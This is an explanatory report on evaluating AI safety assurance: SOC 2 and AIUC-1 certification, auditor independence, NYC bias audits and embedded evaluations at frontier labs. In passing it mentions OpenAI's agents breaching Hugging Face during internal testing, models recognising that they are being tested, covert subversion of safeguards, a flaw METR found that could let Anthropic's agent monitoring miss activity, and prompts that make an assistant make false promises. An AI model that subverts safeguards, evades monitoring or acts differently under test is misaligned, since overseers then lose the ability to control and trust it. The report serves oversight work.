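Exceptions are failures the auditor found when testing individual controls. An exception may not change the opinion if another control limited the damage, so a reader who stops at the opinion will miss it. Auditors also often test small samples. Two failures in 25 is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%. Even if all 25 former employees had lost their access on time, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. A sample this small may be enough for a control that other controls back up, but it can't support a claim like the lender's 1 in 1,000.

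The controls left to the customer, which auditors call complementary user entity controls, are easy to overlook because they often appear in a list near the end of the system description. The vendor designed its own controls assuming that customers would have these in place. If the lender doesn't, it can't rely on the opinion for its own use of the filter. The lender should copy the list into its records and assign each item an owner.

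### Cheap and templated reports

Even a careful reader of a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor did the work. In *Promises of 'fast and easy'*, several CPAs warn that it is becoming less certain that the auditor did. Dozens of software companies now sell tools for preparing SOC 2 reports. These tools can save work, for instance by pulling evidence directly from a supplier's systems instead of relying on dozens of screenshots. But some of the companies promise results in weeks or even hours, and refer their customers to networks of accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports.

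Terry O'Brien of the assurance firm Schellman complains in the article that any five reports from one of the cheaper firms are the same except for the client's logo. Another risk is that a hurried auditor takes the client's word for things that need testing. The tool companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. O'Brien and most of the other critics work for firms that compete with the cheaper ones, so they have an interest in criticizing them, but a reader can check O'Brien's complaint by comparing reports.

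Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA tells its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timetables look unreasonable, the reviewer may compare about five engagements led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work is "nonconforming", meaning that the firm didn't follow professional standards in all material respects.

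The auditor's contract with the tool company can also threaten the auditor's independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns of this risk when an arrangement limits the auditor's ability to set the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. The accounting firm KPMG says that if the auditor breaks the independence rules, the report loses credibility, which hurts the company that ordered it.

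The lender can do a version of the peer reviewers' check. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends requesting the audit firm's peer review report and asking about any ties to tool companies. It also mentions an AICPA database of firms' peer review status. If two of the lender's suppliers use the same audit firm, the lender can compare their reports. It can also ask how many reports the firm signs. If four CPAs sign 1,200 a year, each averages more than one every working day. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urges boards to question the reliability of cheap SOC reports.

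#### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, became the best-known case in March 2026. An anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* of selling fake compliance and hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims about audits. Allegedly, conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and reports described controls as effective even though evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. DeepDelver based the claims partly on leaked documents. If the claims are accurate, IANS Research notes, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that don't reflect real testing.

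Delve denied this, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. In a video on 3 April, its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context.

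Kocalar confirmed on 4 April that Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, according to Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*. In its summary of TechCrunch's reporting, UDLAP, a Mexican university, says that Delve also removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits. Kaushik conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve has therefore accepted that some auditors in its network weren't good enough, but not that anyone fabricated evidence.

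The lender doesn't need to settle the dispute. If a supplier's report came through Delve, the lender can ask whether the supplier took up the offer of a re-audit. For any Type II report, it can ask when the auditor tested each control and drafted the conclusions. An auditor who reached a conclusion in April about a period that ended in June can't have tested the controls for the whole period.

### AIUC-1 and technical testing

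SOC 2 currently has no criteria specific to AI, so even a thorough auditor may never consider how a model behaves. The AICPA proposed changes in October 2026. The draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data, among other subjects (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt it earlier. A separate proposal deals with how suppliers describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

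The new points of focus may change less than they seem to. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a supplier's controls don't have to address every point, provided they materially meet the criteria. Unless the final text is stricter, the vendor could still get a clean report without anyone measuring the filter's detection rate.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to what the lender wants because it requires tests of the agent itself. Its six principles are security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. UiPath, an automation software company, was certified in March 2026. Its certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to an unsigned reference page, *AIUC-1*. KPMG (2026) announced its own certification in August and reported more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make the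 agent state falsehoods or obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. The certificate covers only one KPMG product, aIQ Capture, and the announcement does not give the number of tests the agent failed.

The lender's assistant can waive fees, so it could reasonably count as an agent. Certification might well have exposed its weakness to the sentence that gets it to make false promises. But, like the lender's own attack tests, certification wouldn't show how often ordinary customers get harmful advice.

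On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it for accounting firms. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It would fill a gap, since SOC 2 covers the supplier's controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. But it is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027, so little is known yet about what its reports contain or how often agents fail.

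#### Several roles around one standard

The organisations around AIUC-1 have overlapping interests, and a buyer should know them before relying on a certificate.

- AIUC writes the standard and sells insurance for AI agents. It also issues the certificates, after an outside auditor has done the audit. The reference page *AIUC-1* contrasts this with SOC 2, where the auditor issues the report directly.
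- Accounting firms audit against the standard. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba has provisional accreditation while it completes a "witness audit", in which an assessor observes its work. This accreditation belongs to the AIUC-1 programme and doesn't come from a national accreditation body.
- The law firm Orrick helped to develop the standard, as did the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), one of the firm's partners introduces AIUC as a new client.
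- Certified companies can help to shape the standard. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, holds a certificate and is a technical contributor. KPMG announced its certificate and its plan to join AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders on the same day.
- Anthropic has personal links to AIUC, whose founders include former Anthropic staff. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, among its investors. Some of the agents that seek certification may run on Anthropic's models.

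None of this shows that a certificate is wrong. Companies that build and buy agents know how those agents fail, and a standard written without these companies would probably be worse. But few of these organisations would gain from a stricter standard that fewer agents could pass. The insurer might be an exception, which is AIUC's main argument for combining the roles.

#### The case for joining insurance to testing

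The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argues that businesses hesitate to use agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC ties insurance coverage to audit results, so a company has a financial reason to fix what the audit finds (TechIntelPro, *AIUC Launches with $15M to Build AI Confidence Infrastructure*, 2025). An insurer also loses money when an agent it accepted causes a covered loss, whereas an ordinary certifier keeps its fee. Underwriters Laboratories set a precedent when it began testing electrical products in the 1890s with the support of American fire insurers.

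This is a good argument for losses that the insurer pays, but it doesn't extend to harm outside the policy. Suppose the lender's policy covers losses above $250,000 a year, and the assistant's bad advice costs 200 customers $80 each every month. The customers or the lender bear the full $192,000 a year. The insurer pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to test for that kind of advice. The incentive is also weaker if another insurer carries the risk and AIUC mainly earns fees. Before the lender gives an AIUC-1 certificate extra weight because insurance backs it, it should find out who pays the claims, what the policy excludes and how large a loss must be before the policy pays.

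## Telling an endorsement from an independent check

The invented lender's filter vendor has a web page headed "Why customers trust us". The page shows a partner badge from a cloud company, the logos of 14 banks and a quotation from an industry analyst next to the ISO certificate. The cloud company, the banks and the analyst have not counted the harmful replies the filter misses. Their badge, logos and quotation are endorsements, meaning favourable statements or badges from a party that has not tested the claim or that gains if people believe it. An endorsement can be honest and useful, but a committee that files it with the test results will think it has more evidence than it does.

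### What the common endorsements show

Terms differ between programmes, so the second column gives only the usual practice. A buyer should read the terms of the particular badge or ranking.

| Endorsement | What the giver has usually checked | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner badge | That the product works with the giver's own | Compatibility, and a partner willing to be seen with the vendor | Whether the safety method works |
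| Marketplace listing | Installation, billing and basic security | The product exists and a buyer can install it | The same |
| Consortium membership | An application and often a fee | The vendor follows the subject and may help to write standards | Whether its product meets them |
| Customer logo | Nothing; the customer has let the vendor use its logo | Somebody bought the product | Whether they tested it, or still use it |
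| Supplier's own benchmark | The supplier ran the test | A method that others can repeat, if the supplier publishes it | Results on questions the supplier didn't choose |
| Sponsored report | Anything from one interview to a real test | Whatever the method supports | What the sponsor kept out |
| Analyst ranking | Vendors' answers, demonstrations and customers' opinions | How vendors compare on features, size and service | Error rates |
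| Signed pledge | Nothing; the signatory makes a promise | What the company has said it will do | Whether it has done it |

Wide use is better evidence against failures that are easy to notice. If 14 banks have run the filter for a year, somebody would probably have noticed weekly crashes or half of all replies being blocked. But the filter's log doesn't record the harmful replies it misses, so it could be missing 18% of them at all 14 banks without the banks knowing. The cloud company's reputation is similarly limited as evidence. The company would be embarrassed if a partner's product contained a virus, but hardly anyone would blame it if the product gave a wrong answer about a payment holiday.

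Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some current AI evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models, for instance by their scores on coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it gains if buyers distrust the existing ones, but buyers can easily check whether a benchmark measures either of these things.

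A company can also hold an endorsement and a test result from the same organisation. For example, KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate is based on tests, but KPMG's planned membership of the consortium behind the standard adds no evidence to those tests.

The White House accord is a signed pledge, so the signatures aren't evidence that the six companies' controls work. Two weeks before the signing, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described a wave of similar support for outside testing. OpenAI backed a bill in Congress to require evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators with "employee-like access". The public can hold the companies to such statements, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants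 measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

### Seven questions to ask of any document

The lender can put the same seven questions to a badge, a report or a certificate:

1. Who paid for the work?
2. Who chose its scope?
3. What access did the checker have?
4. What criteria did the checker use, and who set them?
5. Who could block publication?
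6. What happens if the product fails?
7. Did the checker help to build the product, or does it earn money from sales?

Suppose the lender receives three documents about the filter, all invented for this example. The first is the cloud company's "Verified AI Partner" badge. The second is a report by a commercial testing laboratory, which the vendor calls an "independent evaluation" in its brochure. The third is a university group's comparison of five filters, made for a charity that advises people in debt.

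| Question | Partner badge | Laboratory report | University comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The vendor, through an annual fee | The vendor | The charity, from a foundation's grant |
| Who chose the scope | The cloud company; the same checklist for every partner | The vendor; replies in English only | The researchers, after talking to debt advisers |
| Access | The installation files and the manual | Two weeks with the filter, at the vendor's recommended settings | Ordinary accounts, bought without telling the vendors |
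| Criteria | The filter installs, and responds within two seconds | At least 90% of harmful replies caught; set in the contract | Share of wrong repayment answers caught; published before the test |
| Who could block publication | There is no report to publish | The vendor | Nobody; vendors had two weeks to point out factual errors |
| What happens on failure | The vendor fixes the fault and reapplies | Only the vendor sees the report | The researchers publish the result under the vendor's name |
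| Helped to build it, or earns from sales | Yes; it takes 10% of each sale | No | No, but one researcher once advised a rival vendor, and says so |
| Result | Passed | 94% caught | 79% caught |

The badge is an endorsement. The lender can rely on it for compatibility and should ignore it for everything else.

The laboratory report describes a real test, so the lender shouldn't dismiss it. Its main weakness is that the vendor could have blocked its publication. Suppose the filter really catches 82% of harmful replies, and a laboratory tests it on 50. The measured rate will be 90% or higher about 9% of the time by luck alone. If the vendor commissions six such tests and publishes only the best, the chance that at least one reaches 90% rises to about 44%, even if every laboratory does honest work. The lender should therefore ask the vendor for every evaluation it has commissioned, including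 unpublished ones, and ask the laboratory whether the contract lets it confirm that list.

The university comparison is an independent but imperfect check. The charity campaigns for stricter rules on lenders and may have welcomed a bad result. The researchers tested the vendor's standard settings rather than the lender's. Still, 79% is close to the 82% the lender's own validator found, and the two groups worked separately.

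As when it grades research, the lender shouldn't add the answers up into a score, because a report that uses the wrong criteria can't support its claim, however good the other six answers are. A bad answer shows the lender what to verify before relying on a result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest test of whether independence changes what checkers report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years.

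Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which they chose and paid themselves. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

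The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
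4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
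|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for particles in the air that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass and high enough to look real. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. Duflo and colleagues presume that these plants expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

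Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Pay for an audit nearly doubled, and that alone might have helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. With only back-checks, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, since plants would have kept hiring lenient auditors. Random assignment would have failed on its own if the fee didn't cover the work.

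They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution has a legal limit and standard instruments, so a college could repeat a reading and expect roughly the same number. Harmful loan advice has neither, and the model may have changed by the time somebody repeats the test. But the auditors in Gujarat were third parties with licences and term limits, and that hadn't kept them honest while the plants chose and paid them. A lender that is offered an outside evaluation for less than the cost of reading the conversations has the same reason to be suspicious.

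### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain AI tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that the audit must take place no more than a year before the employer uses the tool.

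The auditor calculates "impact ratios" for sex and race. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using a tool with a lower ratio.

#### Few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

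The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output decides the matter by itself, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions, such as a manager's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself how heavily it relies on the tool, and an outsider can't see how it decided. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

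An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit could help somebody sue for discrimination. If employers behave this way, the published audits will make the tools in use look better than they are.

#### What the published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data so others can check the analysis.

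In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. The other audits are less reassuring than they look, because 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also rejects 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced only 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. They acknowledge that the first assumption is extreme, but the gap shows that some of the published ratios are weak evidence.

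Some audits had almost no connection with the tool's real use:

- 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.
- The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.
- One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even where most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

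A vendor told customers that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". No such audit could show that, because the law covers only race and sex, not age or disability. The vendor presented a narrow check as an endorsement.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain these results through interviews with 17 people who worked under the law, including auditors. The law requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools, and even an auditor with no conflict of interest can't find much without data.

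#### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

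This was a kind of back-check, and as with the colleges in Gujarat, the second examiner found much more than the first. The gap doesn't show that DCWP was biased, and carelessness may be the better explanation, since DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though they write for DCI, a firm that sells bias audits. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) gives more concrete reasons to expect it, reporting that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. It also lists algorithmic decision-making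 among the department's early priorities.

The studies of Local Law 144 have no comparison group, so unlike the Gujarat experiment, they can't measure the effect of independence. But they show that requiring an "independent" audit achieves little when the employer decides whether it needs one, picks the auditor, and faces no legal consequence for a bad result.

### Who should pay the auditor

There is a reasonable case for letting the audited company pay. It created the risk and profits from the product, so it seems fair for it to pay. It can hire an auditor next week, without a new law or fund, and the contract can give the auditor access to systems and staff. Customers are unlikely to pay instead, because each would rather wait for another to do it. An auditor with many clients also has a reputation to protect, but this restrains it only if somebody discovers lenient work. In Gujarat, nobody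 systematically uncovered such work until the colleges went back to the plants.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider this arrangement risky. They say the fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor will also want the next contract. Their other proposed safeguards include public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor.

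Brundage and colleagues also want auditors not to depend heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues note that such a cap may not work for frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that earned equal fees from the six signatories of the White House accord, and nothing else, would get almost 17% from each.

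An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other ways to pay. The table adds the main attraction and difficulty of each.

| Who pays | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates an insured risk | They have little reason to look for harm the policy doesn't cover |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't reward a lenient auditor | It needs a competent regulator, and usually a law |
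| Business customers in high-risk sectors | They suffer if the product fails | They have to organise, and the developer may refuse access |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | The developers together may control the body that spends it |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because they have better reasons to want an accurate answer. But the researchers say evidence on the alternatives is limited, and they recommend none of them. In January 2026, they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of that year. Many of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for the insurer AIUC, so some of their employers would gain from more auditing or a larger role for insurers.

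A company could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Suppose eight lenders use the same filter. Each puts $10,000 into a fund, and the filter's vendor matches the total. The lenders' trade association draws one of five qualified laboratories by lot, and the contract says that all eight lenders get the full report. The vendor pays half of the $160,000 but can't choose the laboratory or hide a bad result. The association could spend a tenth of the money on a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI, but it copies more of the Gujarat design than a contract between the vendor and a laboratory it chose would.

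### Evaluators' own ties

An evaluator can refuse developers' money and still depend on them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and decide who gets early access to the next model. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about being left out next time.

Critics have also objected to evaluators' personal ties, Curi reported in September 2026. They singled out people at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and at other evaluators for their closeness to the companies they would police. They also objected to ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. METR investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of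 OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

According to Curi, METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a laboratory are well suited to judging its models.

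The answer about funding is good because it rules out the incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat. The answer about Christiano is weaker. It rules out a conflict with a sitting board member, but talks about a board seat usually begin before the appointment, so a reader would also want to know when the talks began and whether the investigator knew of them. Neither answer addresses METR's need for access.

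The two criticisms also suggest opposite errors. An investigator who is friendly with the laboratories might be too lenient, while one who fears a catastrophe might exaggerate what went wrong. Critics who suspect bias should therefore say which findings they think are wrong and in which direction. Readers can then check those findings against the evidence, which is more useful than guessing at the investigators' loyalties.

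Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave few people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job within an audit, while someone without a direct financial stake leads it and signs the findings. They also suggest that the organisers justify and disclose any such exception.

The proposed replacements have interests too. Contractors such as Booz Allen want repeat business from the clients whose systems they evaluate. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, which would give each reviewer a commercial reason to find fault and an early look at a competitor's product. Curi reports that some people think the rivalry makes such reviews unlikely.

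## Commissioning an outside technical evaluation

Even an evaluator with no ties to a company gives little assurance if it sees only what the company shows it or needs permission to publish its findings. The contract settles most questions of access and publication before testing starts. In 2026, the largest developers began to let evaluators work inside their offices, and the terms they agreed show what to negotiate, even for an evaluation as small as the hypothetical lender's.

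Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, considers that insufficient. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm while the developer uses it internally, long before release. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

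In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and meat factories have long worked on site. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access.

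### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who are independent and have relevant expertise, including knowledge of how tests of frontier models go wrong. They shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when companies adopt Claude, so readers of its findings should know about the partnership.

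In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings). Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a committee should count it as help with development rather than as an outside check.

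Critics have objections to METR besides its personal ties to the laboratories. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The objection about authority would apply to any evaluator Anthropic invited. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, differ because their access comes from law. If an invited evaluator loses access, it can do little except tell the public, so its contract should guarantee its right to do so.

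### Agreeing the scope

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work, which the lender could also commission.

| Kind of work | What the outsiders do | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Run their own tests on the system | The question is how the system behaves | Needs the most access and time |
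| Methodology review | Examine the company's tests and results | The tests are too expensive to repeat | Relies on the company's data |
| Expert probing | Try the system on tasks from their own profession and record their judgements | Nobody yet knows what could go wrong | Gives no reliable failure rate |

OpenAI used the second kind for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It had retrained the models to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them, an experiment few outsiders have the equipment to repeat. Reviewers recommended changes to the experiment, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

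The parties also have to decide who picks the questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four, Mowshowitz reports:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning secret work against their developer's safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
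3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A test can show each of these statements to be false, so the result will be clearer than a general impression of the company's safety. But a developer that writes its own claims can leave out the claim it is least sure of. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is more open-ended. OpenAI selected its largest training run that used reinforcement learning, and METR will set its own priorities within that run.

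A narrow scope can also mislead even when the evaluator does good work. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", which means testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation. If the lender's evaluator tested the filter only on the website, it could report an excellent result even though the filter was switched off in the phone app.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

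Two evaluations of the same claim can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and check more for themselves, and they move from mainly judging a particular system to looking at the whole company.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? | Recommendation |
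|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes; it matched the best existing practice | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal | The developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | No | Research, then early pilots |
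| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nothing that depends on the company's honesty | No | Research, then later pilots |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers 99% of what its AI agents do internally. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring on activity records supplied by the developer and accept the developer's count of total activity. At AAL-2, the auditor might check that count against other internal records and question the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the developer had kept some agents off the records.

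The levels are a proposal in a research paper, so a developer that announces "AAL-2" should say who assigned that level and on what evidence. The agreements of late 2026 seem to go beyond AAL-1 in access to non-public information. Most are narrower in scope than AAL-2, because each evaluator at OpenAI examines a few questions that OpenAI agreed to.

### Access

Evaluators can gather evidence from a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three so that evaluators can compare evidence from different sources. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who assess the same risks, and to get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

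In METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a flaw that could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity and probably not monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the finished model over the internet would have had little chance of finding it.

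OpenAI's pilots give less access than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

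Access to staff is the most disputed term. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing.

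OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its assurance lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

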